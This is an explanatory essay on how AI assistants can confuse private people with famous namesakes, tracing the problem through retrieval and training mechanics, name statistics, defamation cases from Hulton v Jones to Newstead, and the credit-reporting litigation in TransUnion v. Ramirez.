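# When AI Assistants Confuse Private People with Famous People of the Same Name

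## What goes wrong when two people share a name

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions about people by name, and search engines such as Google now place similar written answers above their links. Many people share a name, and an answer that confuses two of them can attribute one person's criminal conviction or entire career to the other.

An assistant can attribute a famous person's record to a private person with the same name, or the reverse. Suppose two women are named Lorna Tavish. One is a film actor whose conviction for tax evasion was widely reported. The other keeps the books for a building firm in Duluth, Minnesota, and has a shoplifting conviction from her twenties that almost nobody remembers. If a landlord asks about Lorna Tavish of Duluth, the assistant might say that she evaded tax. If a charity looking for a gala host asks about Lorna Tavish the actor, the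 assistant might say that she has a conviction for shoplifting.

The two women are *namesakes*, people who share a name or nearly the same name. *Conflation* means treating two people as one, so that an account of one includes facts about the other. In a *merged record*, one account combines facts about both people, such as a statement that the bookkeeper from Duluth served a sentence for tax evasion. The professor in Battle v. Microsoft complained of a merged record that included a namesake's terrorism conviction. In a *substitution*, the whole answer is about the wrong namesake, usually the better-known one. A landlord who asks about a tenant might get the filmography of an actor with the same name. He will probably notice the mistake, since nothing in the answer fits the tenant. A merged record is harder to catch because its correct details make the false one look verified.

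*Disambiguation* means working out which of several people with the same name a question is about, or saying that it is unclear. It depends on a *second identifier*, a fact other than the name that distinguishes one namesake from another, such as age, town, occupation or middle name. The landlord's question included a second identifier, "of Duluth", but the assistant ignored it.

An AI assistant can also make a false statement about a person by inventing it, which is usually called hallucination, rather than by conflating two people. If an answer says that Lorna Tavish robbed a bank, and no one of that name ever did, the assistant has invented the robbery. The difference matters to anyone trying to correct the answer, because a conflation comes from a real court file or news article, often with an age or a town in it that does not fit. An invention has no such source, though failing to find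 one does not prove that it does not exist. Readers usually cannot tell from the wording of the answer alone which error it contains.

### Two ways of producing an account of a person

An assistant can describe a person using patterns its language model learned in training or pages it retrieves when asked. Many products combine the two in one answer.

During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make good predictions more likely. The text includes magazine profiles of the actor and a local paper's item about the bookkeeper, both of which use the name "Lorna Tavish". The model learns associations between the name and the words that tend to occur near it, with no separate entry for either woman. Because the press has written far more about the actor, the associations with films and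 tax will be much stronger. When a later question contains only the name, all of these associations affect the answer. Adding the town helps if the training text linked it to the name often enough, which it may not have done for an obscure person.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a way to turn a language model's output into a knowledge base, a database of facts about distinct things. Disambiguation, or telling apart things that share a name, is a separate step at the core of the method. The label "Faculty of Law" alone turned up more than 300 times, once for each university that has one. The system first uses the facts around a new item to compare it with candidates already in the database. When many entries share a label, the right candidate may not make the shortlist, so items that match nothing go to a second stage. There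 the system writes a short description of the item, searches only entries with exactly the same label, and retrieves those with the most similar descriptions.

A model can also decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers or declines. A circuit, meaning a connected group of internal features, is active by default and leads the model to respond that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a feature for known entities, which suppresses this circuit, so the model answers. The unknown name Michael Batkin does not activate that feature, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently made up the claim that Batkin plays chess.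 The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

Anthropic's examples compare a known name with an unknown one, so extending the result to two people who share a name is an inference, though a natural one. If recognition attaches to the name, a question that gives only the bookkeeper's name should trigger it just as a question about the actor does. The default refusal would then switch off even though the model has almost no information about the bookkeeper, and the model would most likely fill the gap with details from the actor's life. This account of how substitution arises is plausible but not demonstrated. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and the model it studied is now old.

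In retrieval, the system turns the question into a search query, runs it through a search engine, and adds text from the matching pages to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from that text. An *AI summary*, such as Google's AI Overviews, is text that a search engine or assistant writes in this way from several sources.

A search for "Lorna Tavish" returns pages containing that name, whether they are about the actor or the bookkeeper, and the woman with more pages about her tends to crowd out the other. When the model then writes its answer, its input may have no label showing that a page is about somebody else. Linking a record to a person because the names agree, with no second identifier, is *name-only matching*. It produces a substitution if all the retrieved pages are about the actor, and it can produce a merged record if some are about the bookkeeper.

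Retrieved pages have an advantage over learned associations because they often include ages, towns and employers, so the input may contain the details needed to tell the two women apart. They also carry a risk, because an answer with links looks verified. A landlord who follows the link under the tax claim will find an accurate article saying that Lorna Tavish evaded tax, but the article is about the other Lorna Tavish.

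### How many people share a name

Some governments count full names, and the largest figures come from China. CGTN's *Wang remains the most common surname in China* (2020) reports that the most common full name in the Ministry of Public Security's report for 2019 was Zhang Wei, with 252,224 men and 42,058 women, or 294,282 people in total. Wang Wei came second with 287,101 people out of a registered population of 1.4 billion, according to SHINE's *China announces most popular names of 2019*.

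Even in smaller countries, many people can share a full name. In the 2022 census, the Statistical Office of the Republic of Serbia (2024) found over 2,200 people named Dragan Jovanović and around 1,900 named Jelena Jovanović. The official U.S. name tables have no equivalent count of full names. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) accompanies separate tallies of first and last names from the 2020 census. It reports that 16 percent of men have one of the ten most common male names, while a little under 8 percent of women have one of the ten most common female names.

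On 1 January 2019, 39 percent of people in Denmark had a combination of first name and surname that nobody else in the country had, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Navne* (2019). The other 61 percent had at least one namesake, in a country of under six million people. When the statistics office also counted every middle name, the share of people with a unique name roughly doubled, to 79 percent. A second identifier such as a middle name can therefore help a great deal in telling namesakes apart, but people usually leave it out when they type a name into a search box.

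A middle name is most useful for telling people apart when their surname is common. Danmarks Statistik's *Navne* (2015) separates surnames that end in "-sen", such as Jensen and Hansen, from all others. About half the population had a "-sen" surname at the time. The table gives the percentage of each group who were the only person in Denmark with their full name on 1 January 2015.

| Number of names a person has | Surname ends in "-sen" | Other surname |
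|---|---|---|
| Two | 16% | 73% |
| Three | 80% | 99% |
| Four or more | 100% | 100% |

Among the people with two names and a "-sen" surname, 67 percent had a name that at least ten people bore.

People with rare names are also at risk. In the 2019 figures, 7 percent of Danes shared their first name and surname with exactly one other person. If that other person has a widely reported crime or career, it is enough to fill the search results for the name, and the mistake is more convincing because a reader will assume that nobody else has such a rare name. Famous people can also share a name with each other. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) reports that the names in a random sample of 500 ambiguous names each corresponded to 4.6 Wikipedia entities on average.

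A birth date identifies a person better than a middle name does, but in a large enough population it doesn't always single out one person. If the birth dates of China's Zhang Weis were spread evenly across 80 years, about ten of them would share each date. Danmarks Statistik's *Navne* (2024) counts 2,816 men with the first name Jens and the surname Jensen. On the same rough assumption, a little under one in ten of them would share a birth date with another Jens Jensen. The true overlap is probably higher, because names go in and out of fashion, which makes the birth dates of people with the same name cluster.

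Researchers looking for people who had voted twice in the 2012 US election found more than 2.8 million pairs of voting records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. ProPublica reported that they estimated about 30,000 of those pairs were likely to be one person recorded twice, which means roughly 99 in every 100 pairs were two different people. The proportion is so high partly because double voting is very rare, so nearly all the matches are coincidences. In *One Person, One Vote*, Morse, Goel and colleagues (2020) examined a proposal to delete the older of any two registrations with the same name and birth date. In the states where they could check against social security numbers, they found that the proposal could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

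### What a defamation claim requires

A person whose reputation suffers because they were confused with someone else may have a claim for defamation, which covers libel (broadly, written) and slander (spoken). The claim requires a false statement of fact. In the United States, the claimant must also prove publication, identification, harm and fault, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Four elements of libel law* (2001).

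*Publication* here means only that the statement reached someone other than its subject. If the bookkeeper looks herself up and finds the tax conviction, that isn't publication, but the statement is published once the landlord reads the same answer. *Identification* requires that readers could reasonably take the statement to be about the claimant, or "of and concerning" her, as US lawyers put it. *Harm* is damage to reputation. *Libel and Slander* explains that the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law from the American Law Institute, also requires proof of special damages in some cases, meaning specific financial losses such as a cancelled contract.

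Truth is a complete defence, but the statement has to be true of the claimant. It doesn't help the defendant that a different Lorna Tavish evaded tax if readers took the answer to mean the bookkeeper. The burden of proof varies. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the claimant must prove falsity if she is a public official or public figure, or if the matter is of public concern, while on purely private matters many states make the defendant prove truth. Falsity is comparatively easy to show for someone confused with a namesake, because the court file that misled the assistant will often show that the convicted person has a different age or address.

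*Fault* concerns what the publisher knew or should have known about the falsehood, and the law recognises several levels of it. Under *strict liability*, the claimant does not have to prove fault, so even a careful publisher can be liable. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter of a torts casebook, explains that defamation worked this way at common law, the judge-made law that the United States inherited from England. *Negligence* means that the publisher did not know the statement was false, but a reasonable person in its place would have. Justia's *Defamation Law* defines *actual malice* as knowing that a statement is false or acting with reckless disregard for whether it is true, so the term does not refer to spite.

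In US defamation cases, private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence, while public officials and public figures must prove actual malice. A *public figure* is someone whose role, or involvement in a public controversy, opens them to more discussion. A *private individual* is anyone who is not a public figure for the matter in question, regardless of whose name they share.

The two Lorna Tavishes would therefore have to prove different things about the same kind of mistake. The bookkeeper would have to show that the company behind the assistant failed to take reasonable care. The actor, suing over the shoplifting claim, would have to show that the company knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, even though its staff had probably never seen the answer before she complained.

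## Newspapers and namesakes: Newstead v London Express and related rulings

Most of the older law on shared names comes from cases about newspapers, because they print the names of people who have committed crimes, and other people share those names. Courts in England and the United States had to decide whether a man could sue over a report about someone else with his name. English law on this question starts with a case about a newspaper article whose publishers believed the person it named was fictional.

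### The invented Artemus Jones

The *Sunday Chronicle* ran an article about the crowd at a motor race in Dieppe, France. *Hulton and Co v Jones*, a summary of the case that followed, quotes the article as saying that a man named Artemus Jones was there "with a woman who is not his wife". The writer asked who would suppose that Jones was a churchwarden at Peckham. Both the writer and the editor believed that Jones was fictitious.

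A real Artemus Jones practised as a barrister in North Wales. He was not a churchwarden, but he had once worked for the *Sunday Chronicle* and had signed articles in it. Friends of his testified that they had taken the piece to be about him. His own lawyers accepted that the writer and the editor had not known he existed. The jury awarded him £1,750. The paper's owners lost two appeals, the second in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

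In the House of Lords' *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909), which lawyers usually cite by its 1910 law report, Lord Loreburn defined libel as using language that others, knowing the circumstances, would reasonably think defamatory of the person complaining. A publisher who honestly believed a false statement had no defence, and Loreburn saw no reason to treat an honest mistake about the person differently. When the paper's barrister, Norman Craig, argued that the question was who was meant, Loreburn replied, "Is it not rather who was hit?", according to the law report, which a blogger transcribed in *Hulton Co v Jones* (2007).

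The ruling still allowed writers to use plainly fictional characters. The trial judge had told the jury that Jones had no claim if sensible readers would take the character for an imaginary type, like Mr Pecksniff, the hypocrite in Dickens. Jones could win only if readers would think the article described a real person, and those who knew him would think it described him.

The paper was also less innocent than the principle suggests. According to Jones's barrister, its managing director admitted he remembered Jones well and was rather surprised to see the name in print. Loreburn thought the jury could have found some recklessness, which helped explain the large award.

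### The two Harold Newsteads

*Hulton* left open whether a newspaper could defend itself by arguing that its words were true of somebody else. The paper in that case could not argue this because nobody had behaved as the fictional Jones did. The *Daily Express* could make that argument thirty years later.

The paper had printed a photograph of two women from a bigamy case. The caption, quoted in The Spectator (1939), described Harold Newstead as a "30 year old Camberwell man" who had been sentenced to nine months in jail and "liked having two wives at once". This was true of a barman who lived in Crofton Road, Camberwell, in south London. Another Harold Newstead, also about 30, helped his father run a hairdressing business in Camberwell Road. He sued for libel and testified that many of his friends thought the caption was about him. It omitted the bigamist's occupation and street, either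 of which would have shown the hairdresser's friends that it referred to another man.

The newspaper argued that its words referred to a real person and were true of him. The trial judge rejected this defence, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him in November 1939. In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper Ltd*, a summary of the case, Lord Justice du Parcq explains that a jury should consider that a reasonable reader knows a district may contain two people of the same name, and reads "with such care as may fairly be expected of him". That care includes noticing any part of the description that does not fit the claimant.

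A careful reporter could therefore avoid losing such a case, but only because precise details change what readers understand. Du Parcq said expressly that a publisher could not escape liability merely by showing care and good intentions.

The jury could not agree on whether reasonable people would have taken the caption to refer to the hairdresser, and it assessed his damages at one farthing, a quarter of a penny. Press Gazette's *Spitting image* (2001) says he received the farthing, but the case summary reports that the judge entered no judgment because the jury had not agreed on whether the caption identified him. *Newstead* is therefore authority that a true report about one man can defame his namesake, although there was no finding that this report did so.

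The Spectator complained that a paper would now have to describe any Mr Jones so fully that nobody could mistake him for another. "It is hard, it is unreasonable, but it appears to be the law," the magazine concluded. A member of Parliament raised the case within weeks. The Attorney-General replied that the committee reviewing defamation law had suspended its work because of the war (Hansard, 1939).

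### Two American rulings

In 1893, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had reached the opposite result in *Hanson v. Globe Newspaper Co*. The case concerned a comic report from a Boston courtroom, which said that "H. P. Hanson, a real estate and insurance broker of South Boston" had argued with a policeman and paid a ten-dollar fine for evading his car fare. The man on trial was Andrew P. H. Hanson, but the reporter had mistakenly used the name of Hadley P. Hanson, who had the same occupation in the same district.

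Hadley Hanson sued and lost. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, found that the article was not about him, and a majority of the higher court let that finding stand. Justice Knowlton reasoned that defamatory language does harm only by expressing what its author thinks, so a court must determine what the author meant from the words and from circumstances the public could easily discover. The article described a particular prisoner at a particular hearing, and that prisoner was Andrew Hanson. The name was only one piece of evidence, and the rest showed that it was a mistake.

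Knowlton then imagined a libel on "John Smith of Springfield", in a town with five men of that name. He argued that the words refer to one of them and only that man can sue, even though the other four have the misfortune of sharing his name. If they could sue too, a publisher who told the truth about one John Smith might have to pay all the others.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, dissented, and two colleagues joined him. In his view, the name, occupation and district given in the article fitted Hadley Hanson and nobody else. The majority could conclude that the article was about Andrew Hanson only by treating the accusation itself, that the man had appeared in the dock, as part of the description. On that reasoning, Holmes wrote, a paper that falsely accused a man of murder could answer that its report was true of the murderer. Very few readers knew who had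 been in court that day. He compared publishing such a description without knowing whom it fitted to firing a gun into a street and pleading, when a man fell, that no one was known to be there.

In *Washington Post Co. v. Kennedy* (1925), the D.C. Circuit adopted the reasoning of Holmes and of the English judges in *Hulton*. Police had brought Harry P. L. Kennedy back from Detroit to Washington on a forgery charge and recorded both his middle initials in their arrest book. The *Washington Post* dropped the initials and reported the arrest of "Harry Kennedy, an attorney, 40 years old". Harry F. Kennedy, aged about 37, was the only lawyer in the District known as Harry Kennedy. A jury found that the article referred to him, and the appeals court upheld his award.

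The court said it was asking only for accuracy. If the article had included the initials, friends of Harry F. Kennedy would have known that it meant somebody else, and people who knew him slightly could have checked a directory. The US Supreme Court had already ruled similarly in *Peck v. Tribune Company*, a case about a portrait published with statements about another person. As quoted in *Washington Post Co. v. Kelly*, *Peck* makes a publisher of hurtful statements liable if they are false "or are true only of someone else".

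### Whom the writer meant, or whom readers understood

These rulings disagree about whether identification depends on whom the writer meant or on whom readers understood. The gap is narrower than it first appears, because the Massachusetts majority looked for the writer's meaning in evidence that was open to the public. Knowlton doubted that a defendant should ever be allowed to testify about a secret intention, except perhaps where the words fitted two people equally well. In practice, the courts differed over how much a reader knows. Knowlton assumed a reader who knows what happened in court or will find out, while the courts in *Hulton*, *Newstead* and *Kennedy* assumed a reader who has a newspaper and knows the claimant.

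The best argument for judging a report by what the writer meant is that, as Craig told the House of Lords, a writer "cannot know every combination of names in the directory". The Danish figures show that most people in a small country can have at least one namesake. If every namesake can sue, the publisher's liability depends on how common the name is, however well the reporter did the job. The burden also falls on true reports of crime, which the public has good reason to want. Knowlton added that people who care enough about a man to be affected by a report will normally find out whether it is about him.

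On the other side, the harm depends on what readers understand, and they can't know what the writer meant. A customer who stops going to the hairdresser does so because of what he took the caption to mean. The publisher chose the words and usually has the facts that would distinguish the two men, while the claimant had no part in the publication. If he can't recover damages, he alone bears the harm caused by the publisher's omission.

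I find this argument the stronger one when a newspaper has a distinguishing detail and leaves it out, as the *Post* did with Kennedy's initials. Knowlton's assumption that readers will check is also doubtful, because few people search court records before they repeat a story about a neighbour.

The argument is less convincing where a report gives only a name. Holmes himself conceded that, although a proper name always purports to mean one person, when two people share it the only way to tell which one it names is to ask who was meant. His dissent relied on an occupation and a district as well as a name, and the report in *Newstead* gave an age and a district.

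The High Court of Australia accepted the consequence that Knowlton had thought absurd in *Lee v Wilson and Mackinnon* (1934), in which two men named Lee sued over the same newspaper report. The court held that if readers in different circles reasonably understood the words to mean different people, each of those people could sue, even if the writer had meant somebody else.

### How later law softened the rule

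*Hulton* and *Newstead* applied strict liability. American law moved away from it in 1974, when the US Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* that states may not hold a publisher or broadcaster liable without fault for defaming a private individual. RCFP's *TV stations win dismissal of libel, privacy suit by unreachable landlord* (1995) reports that two Washington stations defeated a claim because they had not been negligent in broadcasting police statements about an investigation without the landlord's reply.

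Some of the older claimants could probably have proved negligence. The *Post* printed less than the arrest book contained, the *Globe*'s reporter wrote down the wrong man's initials, and Artemus Jones had worked for the paper that defamed him. Harold Newstead would have had the hardest task. Everything in the caption was correct, so he would have had to argue that it was careless to give no more detail than an age and a district. Knowlton had left open whether a negligence claim might succeed where a true report misled part of the public.

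England kept strict liability but gave publishers ways to avoid it. According to Press Gazette, Parliament created a defence in 1952 for publishers who had taken all reasonable care and offered a correction and an apology. The Defamation Act 1996 replaced that defence with a procedure that also required an offer of compensation.

In 2001 a judge made an exception to strict liability for photographs. An advertisement for an adult internet service had used a picture of a model who closely resembled the claimant. The Law Gazette explains that she should have won under the ordinary rules, since it was reasonable to think that the picture showed her. The judge nevertheless held that strict liability in such a case would interfere unjustifiably with freedom of expression. *O’Shea v MGN Ltd and Free4Internet Net Limited*, a summary of the ruling, quotes him on the "impossible burden" of checking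 whether every true picture resembled someone else. Two lawyers writing in Press Gazette saw no reason why the same reasoning should not apply to namesakes. However, a publisher can add an occupation to a name, while it has no practical way to search for everyone who resembles a model.

The Defamation Act 2013 introduced a broader limit, the *serious-harm test*. A statement is not defamatory unless its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that this depends on the actual effect of the publication as well as on the meaning of the words. A hairdresser would probably fail the test now if his friends asked about the bigamy and accepted his denial, but he might pass it if his customers left. The jury awarded Harold Newstead a farthing, which suggests that it did not think he had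 suffered much.

The test does not excuse an innocent mistake that causes serious harm, and the rule about intention survives. In *Simon and others v Lyder and another* (2019), an appeal from Trinidad and Tobago, the Privy Council cited *Hulton* among the authorities for the principle that a publisher's subjective intention matters only when malice is in issue.

### Age, address and occupation in crime reports

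Court reporters commonly give more than a defendant's name, partly because a namesake might sue. In 2001 the Press Gazette article speculated that the lookalike ruling might let reporters give up the practice. The practice is older than *Newstead*. The reports in all three crime cases included second identifiers, in one case more than forty years before *Newstead*. Those identifiers failed because they fitted both men, or nearly did.

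| Case | What the paper printed with the name | What would have separated the two men |
|---|---|---|
| *Hanson* | Broker, South Boston | The correct initials, A. P. H. |
| *Kennedy* | Attorney, aged 40 | The middle initials, P. L. |
| *Newstead* | Aged 30, Camberwell | Barman, or Crofton Road |

A poorly chosen identifier can do more damage than none. The name "Harry Kennedy" alone could have meant anyone, but adding "an attorney" made Washington readers think of the only lawyer they knew by that name. The three-year difference in age was too small to correct the impression. A reporter who has never heard of the second man cannot know which detail will distinguish the two, so it is safer to give age, address and occupation together, since namesakes are unlikely to match on all three.

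### What a merged record would change

The *Express* caption was a true report about one Harold Newstead that readers could apply to another. It would have been a merged record if it had included a detail true only of the other man, for instance by saying that "Harold Newstead, a Camberwell hairdresser" had been jailed for nine months. The newspaper could not then have argued that its words were true of the barman, because no Harold Newstead was both a hairdresser and a convicted bigamist. The jury would also have found it much easier to agree on which man readers thought the caption described.

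Such a caption might have led to liability even in Massachusetts. Knowlton was willing to assume that words that clearly identify a well-known person are about that person, whatever mistake the publisher made. But a single stray detail might not have been enough for him, since the majority held that the *Globe* article was about Andrew even though it printed Hadley Hanson's initials.

Details that belong to the other person matter too, since du Parcq's reader must not ignore them. If an account says that Lorna Tavish, a bookkeeper in Duluth, served a sentence for tax evasion, her landlord can't tell from it that he has the wrong woman. If the account adds that she starred in several films, he has good reason to doubt that it is about his tenant. A merged record therefore falls most clearly under *Hulton* and *Newstead* when it combines an accusation about one person with the identifying details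 of the other. An American claimant would still have to prove fault, which is harder to locate when software has joined the two records, as the first rulings on AI output show.

In 1893, Holmes described something close to a merged record. He imagined an article that described its subject by "two sets of marks", each identifying a different man, so that some readers reasonably applied it to the first and some to the second. He saw nothing absurd in letting both men sue.

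## Matching by name alone: TransUnion v. Ramirez

Credit bureaus use software to link records to people, so a poor name-matching rule can cause the same mistake thousands of times. In 2011 one such rule linked a California man to a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers.

### The alert at the dealership

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a Maxima. After the couple agreed a price, the dealership ran a credit check on both of them. Ramirez's report, from TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, carried an alert that his name matched one "on the OFAC database". OFAC is the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, and Americans generally may not do business with anyone on its list. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021),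 a salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy it in her own name.

When Ramirez called TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him his report contained no alert. The copy the company mailed him had none either. TransUnion then informed him in a separate letter that his name was a "potential match" for names on the list. He cancelled a family trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer. After he wrote to ask TransUnion to remove the alert, the company did so.

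### What the software compared

When a dealership requested a credit report, it gave TransUnion at least the customer's name and address, which TransUnion used to find the customer's file in its database. TransUnion routinely stored birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers in that database. But to check the government list, it sent only the customer's name to an outside firm, Accuity. Accuity's software compared the first and last names with those on the list, and TransUnion added any match to the credit report without checking it against the customer's file.

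The software matched Ramirez with two men. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave their details in a 2020 opinion reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020).

| Detail | The customer | First listed man | Second listed man | Compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Sergio | Sergio | Sergio | Yes |
| Last name | Ramirez | Ramirez Aguirre | Ramirez Rivera | Only "Ramirez" |
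| Middle name or initial | L. | Humberto | Alberto Cedula | No |
| Birth date | 1976 | 22 November 1951 | 14 January, 1960s | No |

Comparing birth years would have ruled out both men, though the list gave only the decade for one of them. The credit report printed their birth dates along with Ramirez's year of birth, but the salesman refused to look into it. Lord Justice du Parcq's reasonable reader in *Newstead* would have noticed that the dates did not match.

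TransUnion required a second identifier for every other kind of record it collected, such as tax liens and bankruptcies. It treated the government list differently because a name was the only detail that every entry had. This made some entries hard to match, but it doesn't explain why the company ignored a birth date when an entry included one.

In late 2010 TransUnion began to require an exact match of first and last names instead of accepting similar ones. The false-positive rate fell from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. These are presumably percentages of all people checked, not of alerts, because TransUnion could not show that even one of its alerts was correct. At the lower rate, checking a million people would still produce about 5,000 false alerts. As with the search for double voters, the people sought are so rare that nearly every match is a coincidence. The odds can be very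 different when a question contains a famous name.

### Sandra Cortez and the duty of accuracy

TransUnion tightened its matching after losing an earlier case brought by Sandra Cortez. In March 2005 Cortez, who had an excellent credit score, tried to buy a car in Colorado. Her credit report matched her with a Sandra Cortes Quintero on the government list. The finance manager said he would have to check with the FBI, and Cortez spent hours at the dealership before leaving without the car. That evening the dealership told her that she "probably" wasn't the listed woman and could collect the car.

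Cortez contacted TransUnion four times. The company replied that her report contained no such alerts, because the version it gave consumers left them out. When she asked the dealership for a new report in June, the alerts were still there.

She sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Section 607(b) requires credit bureaus and similar companies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of information about the person in a report. This is a duty to take care, so an error alone does not necessarily violate it. Courts weigh the harm an error could cause against the burden of preventing it.

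A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $100,000. The Third Circuit federal appeals court upheld the result in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010). TransUnion's own records gave Cortez's middle name as Jean and her birth date as May 1944, while the listed woman was born in June 1971. The jury could reasonably conclude that the company should have compared the dates.

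TransUnion argued that it had accurately passed on government information and that "match" meant only a possible match. But Cortez objected to TransUnion's decision to connect her with the list, not to the list itself, and the court held the company responsible for that decision. The court also explained that a literally true statement can fall short of maximum possible accuracy. An earlier court had given the example of reporting that someone was "involved" in a credit card scam when she was one of its victims.

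The company's contract with the dealership was no defence either. The dealership had agreed not to turn a customer away solely because of an alert, but the court held that a private agreement could not change the company's duties under federal law.

### Why only 1,853 people could sue

Ramirez filed a class action in 2012 on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a letter like his between 1 January and 26 July 2011. The jury found that the company had wilfully failed to follow reasonable matching procedures. It also found that the company had wilfully broken the law in its mailings by leaving the alert out of consumers' reports and a summary of their rights out of the later letter.

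Each class member was to receive $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million. The Act offers statutory damages as an alternative to proving actual losses. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per member, bringing the total to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*.

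The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that TransUnion's matching was unlawful, and considered who had *standing*, the right to bring a claim before a federal court. Standing requires a concrete harm, and a breach of a statute is not enough by itself. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an intangible harm can qualify if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation.

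Before the trial, both sides agreed that TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, to potential creditors during those seven months. The Court had "no trouble" finding that these people had suffered a harm like defamation. TransUnion objected that calling someone a "potential match" was not literally false, but Kavanaugh thought being labelled a potential terrorist was close enough to being labelled a terrorist.

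The files of the other 6,332 people contained similar alerts, but TransUnion had not sent them to a creditor in that period. Defamation requires publication to someone else, so Kavanaugh compared these alerts to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The claimants also argued that TransUnion might have sent the alerts later. The Court answered that a sufficiently serious and imminent risk could support a request for an injunction, but risk alone could not support a claim for damages.

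The desk drawer comparison is imperfect because a credit bureau keeps its files to sell reports from them. Whether someone fell into the larger group depended partly on whether they had sought credit during a seven-month window. The majority said the main dissent would have let people sue whenever Congress framed a company's duty as owed to individuals. Kavanaugh objected that this would let Congress decide who could sue in federal court, even if nobody had been harmed.

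The Ninth Circuit returned the case to the trial court that August in *Sergio Ramirez v. Trans Union LLC* (2021). At the reduced rate, the 1,853 people would have received about $9.1 million in total. But that rate also covered the claims about the mailings, which the Supreme Court allowed only Ramirez to pursue.

A false record that nobody else has seen is therefore not enough, by itself, for its subject to sue for damages in federal court. The ruling interprets the limits on federal courts, so it doesn't by itself settle which cases state courts can hear. Lorna Tavish the bookkeeper would be in much the same position as the 6,332 class members unless she had evidence that someone else received the assistant's false answer. TransUnion's records showed which creditors had requested a report, but a person usually can't find out who has asked an assistant about her.

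### The 2021 opinion and its withdrawal

That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), which concluded that a company violates section 607(b) if it relies on name-only matching. The CFPB reasoned that the risk of error was high and that companies could relatively easily use more identifiers or leave the record out. If a source contained only names, a company had to consult other sources before including its information in a report.

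The opinion left open whether one extra identifier would be enough. It cited a 2019 settlement with a background-screening company accused of matching criminal records by name and either birth date or address. A court had estimated that more than 125,000 people in the United States were named David Smith, which means that many of them must share a birth date.

Matching by name alone tends to produce more false matches for Hispanic people than for non-Hispanic white people, because their surnames are less varied. Citing census research, the CFPB noted that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it takes 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. Its opinion also warned of a greater risk for Asian and Black people.

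On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew the opinion along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) explains that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the bureau would continue to review the documents. As of May 2026, a legal library's entry still marked the opinion as withdrawn.

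The CFPB's first reason for the withdrawal, given in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), was a general policy of issuing guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. Withdrawing the opinion did not repeal section 607(b), which still requires reasonable procedures. *Cortez* had applied that section to name-only matching more than a decade before the opinion, and the CFPB's director said in 2021 that the interpretation was not new. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

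The loss matters more for enforcement and for companies that want clear instructions. *Cortez* binds federal courts in only part of the country. The Ninth Circuit had also found TransUnion's matching unlawful, but the Supreme Court reversed its judgment on other grounds, so that ruling is weaker support.

### An assistant asked to vet a tenant or job applicant

Whether section 607(b) covers an AI assistant depends mainly on what the company behind it does. The duty applies to *consumer reporting agencies*, which are broadly businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply consumer reports to others. Information about someone's character, general reputation or finances can be a *consumer report* if somebody uses it to decide whether the person is eligible for credit, employment or certain other purposes, or if the company expects it to be used that way or collects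 it for that use. The 2021 opinion treated tenant-screening reports as consumer reports.

A background-screening company that used a language model to write its reports would still be subject to the duty. The Third Circuit held TransUnion responsible even though an outside firm had supplied the matches, and the same reasoning should apply to an outside model. A company that sells an assistant specifically for checking tenants or job applicants would probably be covered too, because it assembles the information for that purpose.

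The law is less clear when a landlord asks a general-purpose chatbot about an applicant. The answer might contain the same accusations as a screening report, and the landlord might use it to reject the applicant. But the chatbot's owner could argue that it provides general answers and does not assemble information to determine who gets a flat. Terms of service that prohibit tenant screening would support that argument. A similar contract clause did not protect TransUnion, but TransUnion was already selling reports to help businesses decide whom to give credit. The argument would be weaker if the owner advertised the chatbot to landlords or knew that they regularly used it to screen tenants.

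The May 2025 withdrawal also removed a 2024 circular that is closer to this question, on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for hiring and promotion (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025).

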